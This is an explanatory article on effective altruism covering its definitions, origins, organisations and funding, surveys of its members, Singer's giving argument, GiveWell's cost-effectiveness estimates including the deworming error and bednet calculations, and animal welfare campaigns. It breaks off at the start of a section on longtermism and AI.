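# Effective altruism: how a search for the most good became a contested movement

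## What effective altruism is and how it was organised

Effective altruism (EA) is an attempt to find out, with evidence and careful argument, how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. It is also the movement of people who act on the answers, usually by giving away part of their income or choosing their work with that aim. The movement grew out of several small circles in the late 2000s and took its name in 2011. Its supporters work mainly on disease and poverty in poor countries, the treatment of farmed animals, and dangers to humanity as a whole, of which advanced artificial intelligence now gets the most attention.

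The movement has no leader or spokesperson, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), but it has very rich donors, ties to the leading AI companies and, lately, powerful opponents. A jury convicted its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted on X that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism", and in October The Economist's cover presented the movement as "this century's biggest idea". Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose work inspired the founders, quoted both in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026).

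### Two definitions

William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher who helped to found several of the movement's organisations, has given a general definition of effective altruism and a stricter one. He drafted the general one for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main support body. It defines effective altruism as using reason and evidence to find out how to "benefit others as much as possible", and then acting on what one finds. MacAskill (2019) admits in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that no definition is official, though most leaders of the movement's organisations endorsed this one.

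His stricter version, written for philosophers, has two parts. The first is using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, tentatively understanding the good "in impartial welfarist ...". The second is using the findings to try to improve the world.

"Welfarist" means that wellbeing is what makes an outcome good, and "impartial" means that everyone's wellbeing counts the same. More exactly, MacAskill holds that two possible worlds, A and B, containing the same finite set of individuals are equally good if each individual in A can be paired with one in B who has the same level of wellbeing. For example, if Ann's life goes well and Ben's goes badly in A, and they swap places in B, neither world is better. Because the condition only compares worlds with the same individuals, people who disagree about whether it is good to create extra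 happy lives can all accept it. "Tentatively" means that this whole idea is a working hypothesis.

The definition is maximising only with respect to how well people use whatever they have set aside for doing good. It does not specify how much they should set aside. MacAskill also accepts evidence other than randomised trials, in which researchers compare people who get a treatment with others who by chance do not. No trial could measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, and he counts theoretical models and rigorous argument as part of the scientific method too. This allows effective altruism to include causes for which nobody has trial data.

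MacAskill also kept moral duties out. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent opposed putting any requirement of sacrifice into the definition and only 12.5 per cent wanted one. Singer's own version is different, because he holds that we should do the most good we can. Ordinary participants seem closer to Singer than the definition would suggest: of 1,843 people who answered a survey in 2017, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity. (Anyone could answer, so these figures are only suggestive.)

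MacAskill says openly that he designed his definition of effective altruism to match what the movement's leaders were doing and to be useful to people with many different moral views. Such a definition is hard to object to, so disputes about effective altruism tend to be about what people have done under that name.

The term "effective altruism" refers to both a field of inquiry and a social movement. An economist can study which health programmes save the most lives per dollar without being involved in the movement. Fraud by a prominent member would not change whether bednets prevent malaria, though it may be highly relevant to the movement's judgement about people.

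Participants share some vocabulary. A cause area is a broad problem that money or work can go to, such as global health, farmed animals or AI risk. Cause prioritisation means comparing cause areas to decide which should get additional money or work. A common rule of thumb combines estimates of how much good solving a problem would do, how much of the problem extra resources would solve, and how little money and work it already gets. Counterfactual impact is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. A doctor who takes a post that an equally good doctor would otherwise have filled may treat thousands of patients but have very little counterfactual impact.

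Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. A grant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 50,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 50 lives. By this measure it is better than a grant that is certain to save 40. Much of the disagreement about the movement's priorities is about how far to trust these calculations when the probability is a guess.

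### Three groups that converged

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were working at a hedge fund when they began asking charities what donations achieved. Dissatisfied with the answers, they founded GiveWell in 2007 to do the research themselves and publish it. GiveWell recommends a short list of charities, most of which work on health in poor countries.

In Oxford, effective altruism grew out of moral philosophy. Singer had argued in 1972 that people in rich countries ought to help distant strangers as readily as they would save a child drowning in front of them, and the American philosopher Peter Unger made a similar case in 1996. According to *History of EA*, a post on the movement's online forum, such arguments led the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord to set up Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members promise to give at least a tenth of their income, for life, to the organisations they think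 most effective. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and together pledged $21 million. Ten years later, MacAskill counted more than 3,500 members, who had promised over $1.5 billion in lifetime donations.

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd widened the question from donations to careers. In February 2011 they soft-launched a project called High Impact Careers, which became 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life. An online chronology, the *Timeline of effective altruism*, dates its founding to October of that year. The project became known for promoting earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income.

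The remaining circle had little to do with charity. The rationalist community gathered around LessWrong, a forum started in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. Its members wanted to reason better and worried about what very capable AI might do. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which set out in 2000 to speed up AI development and turned to the dangers only some years later. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Bostrom had argued in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", that enormous numbers of happy lives depend on whether and when humanity spreads beyond Earth. The paper influenced what became longtermism, the view that improving the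 long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. It also influenced AI safety, the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm.

The circles overlapped from early on. Ord, who founded Giving What We Can, also held a post at the Future of Humanity Institute. Many people who later joined the movement had already met on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians.

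### The choice of a name

By the middle of 2011, the Oxford groups Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to hire staff. To do so, they planned to register a single charity over both groups, with the working title "High Impact Alliance", but it still needed a name. They also needed a word for the kind of person they were trying to recruit. People half-jokingly used "super-hardcore do-gooder", and in an email that October MacAskill complained that "do-gooder" was the current term "and it sucks". He recounts this in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014).

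In November the directors of both groups decided to choose the name by vote. One of them sorted the suggestions into three lists of words. The first had nouns for the person, among them "altruist", "utilitarian", "humanist" and "benetarian"; the second had qualifiers such as "hardcore", "rational", "optimal" and "effective"; the third had words for an organisation. This produced a shortlist of fifteen combinations, including Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community, Evidence-based Charity Association and Big Visions Network. Seventeen people voted, including Ord, MacAskill and Todd, and Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin. Michelle Hutchinson, one of the first planned employees, had preferred "rational altruism". MacAskill had pushed for the winning name, but he recalls that nobody felt very strongly. His 2019 chapter dates the vote to 3 December 2011 and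 his 2014 account to 5 December. The 2014 date is probably more reliable, because he wrote that account while going through the old emails.

Readers of MacAskill's history pointed out earlier uses of the phrase. Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" in 2007, and the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the technological future, had a page on "EffectiveAltruism" as early as January 2003. Yudkowsky replied that a single use hardly amounted to coining the term.

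The founders had not planned for the term to catch on. They meant the Centre to be a legal entity without a public face, and MacAskill thought the idea too abstract to spread. Mark Lee, one of the seventeen voters, and Geoff Anders, of the research group Leverage, disagreed, and MacAskill later conceded that they were right. In *A Name for a Movement?* (March 2012), the programmer Kaufman listed eight names then in use, leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving", and asked for suggestions. In February 2013 he added a note that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism". MacAskill gives much of the credit for establishing the term to a TED talk Singer recorded the following month.

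### The organisations and their money

In 2015 and 2016 the Centre took over the movement's conferences and Giving What We Can, and began to act as a central organisation. In 2022 the part of the Centre that handled legal and administrative work for many projects renamed itself Effective Ventures, and the Centre became one of several projects inside it. After FTX collapsed, the projects began to leave and set up on their own.

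| Body | What it does | Earlier names and legal home |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell (2007) | Researches charities and recommends where to give | Independent throughout |
| Giving What We Can (2009) | Runs the 10 per cent pledge | Left Effective Ventures in August 2024 |
| 80,000 Hours (2011) | Advises people on careers | First High Impact Careers; has also left Effective Ventures |
| Centre for Effective Altruism (2011–12) | Runs conferences, the EA Forum, courses, support for local groups, and EA Funds | Last project left inside Effective Ventures in early 2026 |
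| Effective Ventures (name from 2022) | Gave the central projects a legal home | Grew out of the original Centre |
| Good Ventures (2011) | Holds and grants the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | No change of name |
| Coefficient Giving (name from 2025) | Researches and directs grants for Good Ventures and other donors | Open Philanthropy; before 2017, part of GiveWell |

*Building sustainable momentum*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's own account of 2025, describes an organisation that is recovering. The Centre grew from 42 staff to 66 in a year and spent $21.8 million on operations, excluding grants made by EA Funds. EA Funds, which merged into the Centre in July 2025, pools smaller donations and distributes them to work on animal welfare, global health, the long-term future and the movement's own infrastructure. At the start of 2026, the Centre still planned to leave Effective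 Ventures by the middle of the year.

Most of the money from large donors comes from one couple. Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, decided to give away most of their fortune and set up Good Ventures in 2011. They worked with GiveWell to look for good uses of the money beyond GiveWell's usual charities. The joint project took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving because it now advises many other donors as well as the couple, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

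The organisation has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to a press release from Coefficient Giving (2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had contributed more than $300 million over the previous two years, most of it for global health. Despite these contributions, Moskovitz and Tuna remain by far the movement's largest source of funds.

Their money reaches the other bodies too. Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes that GiveWell recommends, and it also covers up to 20 per cent of GiveWell's running costs. The two organisations have separate staff and finances, but Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld, who now runs GiveWell, sits on Coefficient Giving's. When the Centre for Effective Altruism prepared to leave Effective Ventures, Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) recorded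 a grant of $460,000 towards the cost, with a further grant to the American arm. The Centre's leaders consider dependence on a single funder a risk to the movement, and they took over EA Funds partly to bring in other donors.

### Who takes part

The number of effective altruists depends on the definition. Singer speaks of tens of thousands, meaning people who give to effective charities or choose their careers on this basis. In 2020 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, estimated the size of a more narrowly defined community. Its *How many people are there in the EA community* used outside figures to estimate what share of highly engaged people had answered its survey, then scaled up the number of respondents. From 926 highly engaged respondents, it estimated that there were 2,315 such people in all, which implies that about 40 per cent had answered. It estimated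 that 6,500 people were active in the movement, with a 90 per cent interval from 4,700 to 10,000.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has more recent figures, but they measure contact with its own programmes. In *CEA is growing again*, Angelina Li reported that about 58,000 people took at least one active step in 2025, up from 47,000 the year before. Reading three pages of the website was enough to count. About 10,000 people engaged in more than a one-off way, and 2,943 attended one of the main EA Global conferences, which select their participants. Judging by all these figures, the movement has a few thousand committed people and a much larger fringe.

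Most of what is known about effective altruists comes from the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities runs and anyone can take. The 2024 edition had 2,078 respondents, roughly 40 per cent fewer than in 2022. Nobody knows how well they represent the movement, and the researchers suspect that less engaged people are missing. Of the respondents, 68.8 per cent were men and 26.3 per cent women, and three quarters identified as white. Their average age was 32.4, up from 27.4 in 2014. About 57 per cent had full-time jobs and 23 per cent were students.

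They are also unusually well educated. In the 2019 survey, published by Rethink Charity, over 90 per cent had or were studying for a degree or other post-secondary qualification. Of those who named a university in 2024, almost 30 per cent had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and Oxford was named most often. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5 per cent on the right. Nearly half were vegetarian or vegan. As their main way of having an impact through their careers, 18.5 per cent chose research and 15 per cent chose earning to give, up from 10.2 per cent two years before.

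Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found that 34.4 per cent of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5 per cent in the United Kingdom and 32 per cent in the rest of Europe. London had the largest share of any city, at 6.7 per cent, just ahead of the San Francisco Bay Area, but most respondents lived outside the main hubs. Only about 7 per cent lived in low- and middle-income countries, home to most of the people GiveWell's charities help.

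### Turning points, 1972–2026

- 1972: Peter Singer publishes "Famine, Affluence, and Morality".
- 2003: Nick Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste".
- 2007: Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld found GiveWell.
- 2009: Toby Ord sets up Giving What We Can in Oxford.
- December 2011: Seventeen people vote for the name Centre for Effective Altruism.
- 2015: Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* appear.
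- June 2017: Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell.
- August 2022: MacAskill publishes *What We Owe the Future*, a book-length case for longtermism.
- November 2022: FTX collapses and its charitable foundation shuts down.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy renames itself Coefficient Giving.
- September 2026: The US Department of War declares for "Americanism, not effective altruism".
- October 2026: The Economist puts effective altruism on its cover.

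## The case for giving where it measurably does most

The founders of effective altruism started from a moral claim and an empirical one. Peter Singer argued that people who can prevent deaths without giving up much ought to do it. Toby Ord added that some ways of spending money on health do hundreds or thousands of times more good than others. GiveWell has tried to find the ways that do the most good and to estimate how much their results cost.

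### Singer's argument

Singer wrote his essay in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into destitute refugees. Rich countries could have prevented most of the suffering and had chosen not to. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, derives a duty to give in a few steps:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
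2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving to relief organisations, without a comparable sacrifice.
4. So they ought to give, and they act wrongly if they do not.

Most of the controversy is about step 2, which Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* treats as the core of the essay. Singer supports it with the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in to save the child would muddy a passer-by's clothes, but almost everyone agrees that the passer-by ought to do it. Step 2 explains why, and it applies regardless of how near the victim is or how many other people could help. If it is correct, a person with money to spare ought to help a starving refugee, just as the passer-by ought to save the child.

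Singer also offered a more moderate principle, quoted in *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing "anything morally significant". Under the strong principle, people must give until a further gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it prevents, which would leave them almost as poor as the refugees. Under the moderate one, they may stop as soon as giving would require them to sacrifice something morally significant, which does not include new clothes bought only to look well dressed. Singer thought the strong principle correct, but argued that even the moderate one would change our way of life completely.

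He did allow for an economic limit. A country that gave away 40 per cent of its national income might slow its economy so much that it gave less than if it had given 25 per cent of a larger income.

The pond case does not prove Singer's principle, because people can agree that they should save the child for a narrower reason, such as a duty to rescue anyone they come across in an emergency. Singer's critics have therefore looked for a morally relevant difference between the pond and the famine.

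### Distance, special ties and the size of the demand

Levov first heard about the pond at a college talk by a prominent effective altruist and missed the rest of the talk because so many objections came to mind. One was that the speaker wanted money for someone on the other side of the world "with whom I have no connection". Singer answers that nearness makes us more likely to help someone but doesn't show that we ought to help them first. Nearness once mattered in practice because people knew best what their neighbours needed, but trained aid workers and fast communication have removed most of that advantage. Philosophers still disagree about whether distance in itself can affect how strong a duty to rescue is. Frances Kamm has used pairs of imaginary cases to argue that it can, while Peter Unger used similar cases to argue that it cannot.

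Another objection concerns special ties. Parents owe their own children more than they owe strangers, and many people believe something similar about friends and fellow citizens. In the 1972 essay, Singer partly allows for this by counting harm to a donor's dependants as a reason against giving. He later defended parents' partiality on the impartial ground that children do better when particular adults love and look after them. Bernard Williams thought such justifications miss the point. In his view, a man who first checks that morality permits him to save his drowning wife before a stranger has had "one thought too many". But even if Williams is right, many people in rich countries have money left after doing everything they owe their families.

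The hardest problem for the strong principle is how much it demands. The passer-by saves one child and goes home, but a donor who has paid to save one life has just as good a reason to pay to save another the next day. Singer does not think this refutes him, because a moral argument can be sound even if it requires more than people want to give. He also considers the worry, which he finds in Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, that people will ignore a moral code that demands too much. He replies that what people find possible depends a great deal on what others around them do. He later recommended a much gentler public standard, a percentage of income that rises with earnings, because he thought it would raise more money. This is consistent with the strong principle, but the principle no longer directly determines what donors should do.

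Some critics think that each person owes only a fair share. Singer discussed a simple version of this view in 1972. If £5 from everyone able to give would be enough for the refugees, it seems that nobody owes more than £5. Singer answers that many people will give nothing, and a donor who knows this also knows that giving more will prevent more suffering. The philosopher Liam Murphy later defended the fair-share view at length, arguing that it is unfair to make people do more because others do less. That may well be unfair to the donor, but it is more unfair to the child if nobody rescues them.

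Most of these objections lower the amount people should give without refuting the moderate principle. The exception is the libertarian view that we have duties not to harm strangers but none to help them, which contradicts step 2 in both forms. William MacAskill's definition of effective altruism avoids this dispute because it requires no sacrifice.

Giving What We Can's pledge is a practical response to how much Singer's argument demands. The argument doesn't lead to the figure of a tenth, and the moderate principle would probably require more of a well-paid person. But a fixed share is easy to plan for, and members know when they have done what they promised. By 2019, about 3,500 members had promised $1.5 billion, or roughly $430,000 each over a lifetime, but that total depends on their future incomes and on whether they keep giving. When Giving What We Can evaluated its work from 2020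 to 2022, it estimated that each new pledge brought highly effective charities a little over $20,000 that they would not otherwise have received, and that it had raised about $30 for every dollar it spent. The $20,000 estimate is a better guide to what a pledge achieves than the $430,000 average because it allows for members who would have given anyway and for those who stop, though it is still the organisation's assessment of itself.

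### How much the options differ

Singer argued that people should give to relief organisations, but his argument offers no help in choosing between them. Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, argued that this choice has great moral importance. His best-known example compares guide dogs with eye surgery. Training a guide dog and its new owner in the United States costs about $40,000. Ord put the cost of surgery for trachoma, an eye infection that can lead to blindness, at less than $20 per patient in Africa. The same $40,000 would therefore pay for more than 2,000 operations.

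Later checks weakened this comparison. Singer had repeated it in a TED talk, using a more cautious figure than Ord's $20, and had spoken of "curing" blindness. In an online discussion, *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs*, he admitted that he should have said "preventing", since the surgery stops further damage but does not restore sight. GiveWell later suggested a rough figure of $1,000 for each case of severe visual impairment reversed, and warned that its estimates tend to become less favourable as it studies a programme more closely. At that price, $40,000 would help 40 people, which is still a very large difference but one-fiftieth of the original.

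Ord's broader evidence came from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 reference work that compared health programmes in poor countries. It measured benefits in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death, or the equivalent lost to illness. Across 108 programmes, $1,000 averted between 0.02 and 300 DALYs, with a median of about 5. The best programme was therefore 15,000 times as effective as the worst, a figure that Giving Compass, a website for donors, repeats in its summary of the essay. For most donors, the more useful comparison is between the best programme and the median, which differ by a factor of 60.

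Such a spread is partly real and partly the result of errors in the estimates. The estimates at the very top of the list are more likely than the rest to be too high. The deworming estimate, which was second from the top, turned out to be wrong by a factor of almost a hundred.

### The deworming error

DCP2 put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY. An article in The Lancet used the figure, and aid organisations, GiveWell and Giving What We Can cited it. In 2011 GiveWell tried to find out how the researchers had calculated it, and wrote to six scholars over several months. Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, used the references they supplied to make an independent estimate of the cost, which was far higher. The scholars then sent the original spreadsheet.

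GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes five errors in the spreadsheet behind the estimate. Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from reducing a single symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet treated everyone at risk of this symptom as suffering from it, although only about 5 per cent did, which overstated the number of cases by a factor of 20. It also applied figures meant for a million children to about 200,000, which added another factor of five. Because somebody had swapped two numbers in an official table, the spreadsheet gave the symptom a severity weight of 0.463, almost as bad as blindness, instead of the correct 0.024.

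With all five errors corrected, the cost rose to $326.43 per DALY. In Ord's units, that is about 3 DALYs per $1,000, so one of the best programmes on the list fell below the median. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic because it left out long-term effects. Including them lowered the cost to $138.28 per DALY.

Accounts of who found the errors differ, but GiveWell deserves most of the credit. Its 2011 post is detailed, and the people who produced the estimate confirmed the major mistakes after GiveWell sent them a draft. Colin Mathers, who worked on the official severity weights, told GiveWell that his team had already noticed the swapped numbers and corrected them in the World Health Organization's own spreadsheets. In a later summary, GiveWell attributed the bad figures to the World Health Organization, one of four bodies behind the project. Another, much less serious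 mistake in the DCP2 spreadsheet came to light when David Barry worked through GiveWell's calculations for a guest post that GiveWell published in 2013.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on how people rate their own lives, later found a separate weakness in GiveWell's deworming model. In *Deworming and decay*, it pointed out that the model assumed 40 years of higher income with no decline, although the main study behind the model showed the effect shrinking. GiveWell accepted part of the criticism in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* and put a 50 per cent weight on the decline being real.

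These cases show why checking figures matters so much to this approach. Unlike someone who gives to a familiar local charity, a donor who follows the highest number on a list relies on the calculations behind it, and in 2011 one of the highest numbers was wrong.

### From a bednet to a death averted

GiveWell concluded that it should rely less on published estimates whose calculations it could not see, so it builds its own and publishes most of them. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* explains a $96 million grant, made in December 2024, for insecticide-treated nets in Nigeria and three other countries. The calculation for Nigeria starts with an arbitrary $1 million.

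| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $20.20 | Charity's cost data and surveys of net use |
| Children reached | about 49,500 | Arithmetic |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | Judgement from sparse survey data |
| Extra children protected | about 38,500 | Arithmetic |
| Years of effective protection | 1.2 | Field data on wear, with judgement |
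| Yearly death rate from malaria under five | 0.68% | Statistical models, with judgement |
| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | Randomised trials, with adjustments |
| Deaths averted under five | about 170 | Arithmetic |
| Cost per death averted | about $5,875 | Arithmetic |

A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver. Reaching a young child costs four times as much because many nets go to older people and some go unused. Preventing a child's death costs thousands of dollars because most of the children would have survived without a net. Of the 38,500 extra children, about 260 a year would otherwise die of malaria, and nets prevent roughly half of those deaths for a little over a year.

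Randomised trials support only one of these inputs, the reduction in deaths. GiveWell relies mainly on a review by Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in summarising medical evidence. The review covered 23 trials and found about 17 per cent fewer child deaths from all causes, but GiveWell still has to judge what this means for malaria deaths in a different place and decade.

The malaria death rate affects the result more, and the evidence for it is weaker. GiveWell combines estimates from international statistical models and admits that it does not understand well why they differ. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the true rate is between 0.34 and 1.02 per cent. The cost per death averted would double to about $11,750 at the lower rate and fall to about $3,900 at the higher one. The share of children who would have had a net anyway makes less difference. Using the 15 per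 cent given elsewhere in the same document would reduce the cost to about $5,400.

GiveWell also compares nets with programmes that do not save lives, using a scale on which doubling one person's spending for a year counts as 1 and averting a young child's death counts as 116. The second number is a moral judgement, so no trial could produce it. Averting young children's deaths accounts for half of the benefits of nets in the model, and that half alone makes nets six times as good as giving the same money to poor households in cash. Averting deaths among older people accounts for another 20 per cent, and higher earnings in adulthood for the remaining 30 per cent. The evidence on earnings comes from studies of past malaria eradication in the Americas and India.

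Together, these benefits make nets about 12 times as good as cash. GiveWell then adds 53 per cent for benefits and drawbacks outside the main model, and takes off 4 per cent for risks with the charity and 15 per cent because other funders might have paid for some of the nets. The final estimate is 15 times as good as cash, with a cost per life saved of about $4,300. These three adjustments would lower the cost only from $5,875 to about $4,700, so the full model evidently contains a further step.

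In *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*, the Happier Lives Institute made most of its proposed corrections to these calculations at once, and the estimated effect of nets fell by 29 per cent. That would matter to a donor choosing between two good health charities, but it would not make nets a poor use of money.

GiveWell's largest grant so far applies the same method on a bigger scale. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a grant of $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. It counts only 46 million of the nets as additional, because the Global Fund, an international body that finances work against malaria and other diseases, would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets itself. The Global Fund will now spend that money on delivering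 the nets that GiveWell's grant buys. GiveWell therefore puts the cost at $6 per additional net rather than $3. It also worries that other funders will hold back in future if it becomes the country's main funder of nets.

Before making the grant, GiveWell checked whether earlier campaigns in the country had worked, using a large household survey from 2023–24 and differences in when provinces received nets. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that children born in the year after a campaign had 16 per cent lower mortality than those born just before it. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this result alone is consistent with no effect. The evidence was stronger when GiveWell tested all the groups born after a campaign together (p = 0.021). Its model had implied that mortality would fall by at most 14 per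 cent in these areas.

The survey result is therefore consistent with the forecast, but too imprecise to confirm it. GiveWell makes stronger claims in its more popular accounts. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* states in a heading that nets "significantly reduce child deaths" there, and *Podcast Episode 29* gives the fall in the risk of death as around a quarter. The 16 per cent is the safer figure, since GiveWell published it with its method and margin of error. An outside researcher has repeated the analysis, and GiveWell was still reviewing the results when it announced the grant.

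Donors cannot check all of this themselves, so they also have to trust the people who do. GiveWell damaged that trust in its first year. In late 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld promoted it on blogs and forums under false identities, asking where to find good information about charities and then recommending GiveWell in reply. Its board investigated, fined each of them $5,000 and demoted Karnofsky from executive director to programme director. He later became co-executive director and held that post until 2017. GiveWell now keeps a public list of its mistakes and has published far more of its reasoning than most charities do. The deception was about publicity and does not affect the bednet figures, which other people can recalculate.

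### Farmed animals

Nothing in Singer's first two steps limits the argument to humans. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argued that equal suffering deserves equal consideration regardless of species. People raise and kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and charities spend very little on them. Anyone who accepts Singer's view therefore has a reason to look for cheap ways to reduce animals' suffering.

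The best-known attempt is the campaign against cages for laying hens. A typical battery cage gives each bird less floor space than a sheet of paper. Groups such as The Humane League ask restaurant chains, food manufacturers and supermarkets to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and organise protests and bad publicity against companies that refuse. One agreement can affect millions of birds without campaigners having to persuade individual shoppers.

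According to the US Department of Agriculture, about 6 per cent of American laying hens lived outside cages in 2015 and about 40 per cent did in 2024, a difference of roughly 100 million birds at any one time. In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities estimated that corporate campaigns had affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life for each dollar spent. The range is wide because it was unclear how many companies would keep their promises and how soon they would have changed anyway. Many did keep them, but several large American grocers fell short of pledges due by 2025. Laws in California, Massachusetts and other states also contributed to the shift away from cages, and many of the same groups had campaigned for those laws.

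Unlike GiveWell's figures, these count hens moved from cages to barns, where the birds can walk, perch and lay in nests but still live in crowded conditions. They do not measure how much better the hens feel, and no trial has compared a year in a barn with a year of human life. The campaigns have a strong claim to have changed the living conditions of a very large number of animals at low cost. Whether they do more good than bednets depends on how much a hen can suffer and how much that suffering matters.

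### What the totals can show

In the middle of 2025, GiveWell reported that donors had given over $2.6 billion to everything it recommended. Around $1.4 billion of this had gone to its current Top Charities, the four programmes in which it has most confidence, and GiveWell attributed 340,000 lives saved to that portion. In an account of its methods, GiveWell (2021) gives a slightly later figure of $1.45 billion for the years 2009 to 2024, which works out at about $4,300 per life. Some accounts set the 340,000 lives beside the full $2.6 billion, but dividing that total by the number of lives would wrongly suggest a cost of about $7,600 each.

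It is easy to make the same mistake with the newest totals. GiveWell (2019), on a statistics page last updated in October 2026, reports more than $3.5 billion directed by September 2026 and over 430,000 deaths averted by money from 2009 to 2025. On its home page, GiveWell puts the two numbers side by side and says that "these donations" will save the lives. But the money includes grants from 2026, which the estimate of lives leaves out, and funding for programmes whose main purpose is not to prevent deaths.

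Those other programmes are growing. GiveWell (2025) expected its 2024 grants to save 74,000 lives, but only 17 of the 55 grants contributed to that estimate. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell raised $616 million in the year to January 2026 and directed $427 million, of which 71 per cent went outside the Top Charities, including to safe water and iron supplements against anaemia. The report's estimate of 86,000 lives saved covers only the grants that aimed mainly to reduce deaths, so it leaves out most of the good that the other grants may do.

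The totals for lives saved are forecasts. Nobody could count the 430,000 survivors, because a child saved by a net looks the same as one who would have lived anyway. GiveWell estimates each grant's effect when it makes the grant and does not revise the figure when its model changes, though it has begun to review some past grants. For money from 2009 to 2019, it assumes each programme achieved as much per dollar as in 2021. It considers this cautious because it believes the best opportunities were cheaper in earlier years.

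Adding up many grants does not remove the uncertainty, because many of the estimates share the same assumptions. Errors would partly cancel out if GiveWell were too optimistic about some places and too pessimistic about others, but if the statistical models overstate deaths from malaria everywhere, the total is too high by a similar proportion. Even so, halving the estimate for 2009 to 2025 would leave about 215,000 deaths averted. The trials and the survey data from Congo make it very hard to believe that the true number is close to zero.

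More than one organisation can claim credit for the same donation. Coefficient Giving (2026) and GiveWell each announced the $276 million for Congo as its largest grant. Coefficient Giving paid $212 million of it, so adding the two organisations' totals together counts that money twice. Singer's charity, The Life You Can Save (2026), avoids this by leaving out gifts that its supporters make through GiveWell, and it admits that it cannot measure its influence precisely. GiveWell has cut back on tracking donations that people make directly to its recommended charities because it finds them too hard to verify.

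Effective altruism's share of the credit for this is harder still to determine. Coefficient Giving provided $100 million, or about 16 per cent, of the money GiveWell raised in 2025, and individuals and family foundations provided the rest. More than 35,000 people gave that year, several times the number that Rethink Priorities counted as active in the movement in 2020. Many of these donors probably wanted a reliable charity and have never called themselves effective altruists.

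## The case for putting the long-term future and AI first

A donor can accept the case for bednets and still doubt that they are the best use of the next dollar. Singer argued that a child's distance from the donor makes no moral difference, and it is hard to see why the child's date of birth should. Work on different problems may vary in value as much as Ord's health programmes do, and a donor who compares only health charities would miss those differences. Even GiveWell's estimates depend partly on judgement, so a lack of trial data need not rule a problem out. People who reasoned this way began to compare problems of every kind, including ones that might cause harm centuries from now. Many concluded that existential risk should come first, and AI before the other existential risks.

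### Comparing whole problems

The usual method of comparison has three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving devised it under an earlier name. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it a mathematical form, with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
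- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar, because the other terms cancel.

80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on reducing factory farming. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the spending on either problem would solve a tenth of it, and that smaller increases would solve a proportionate share.

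| | Global health | Factory farming |
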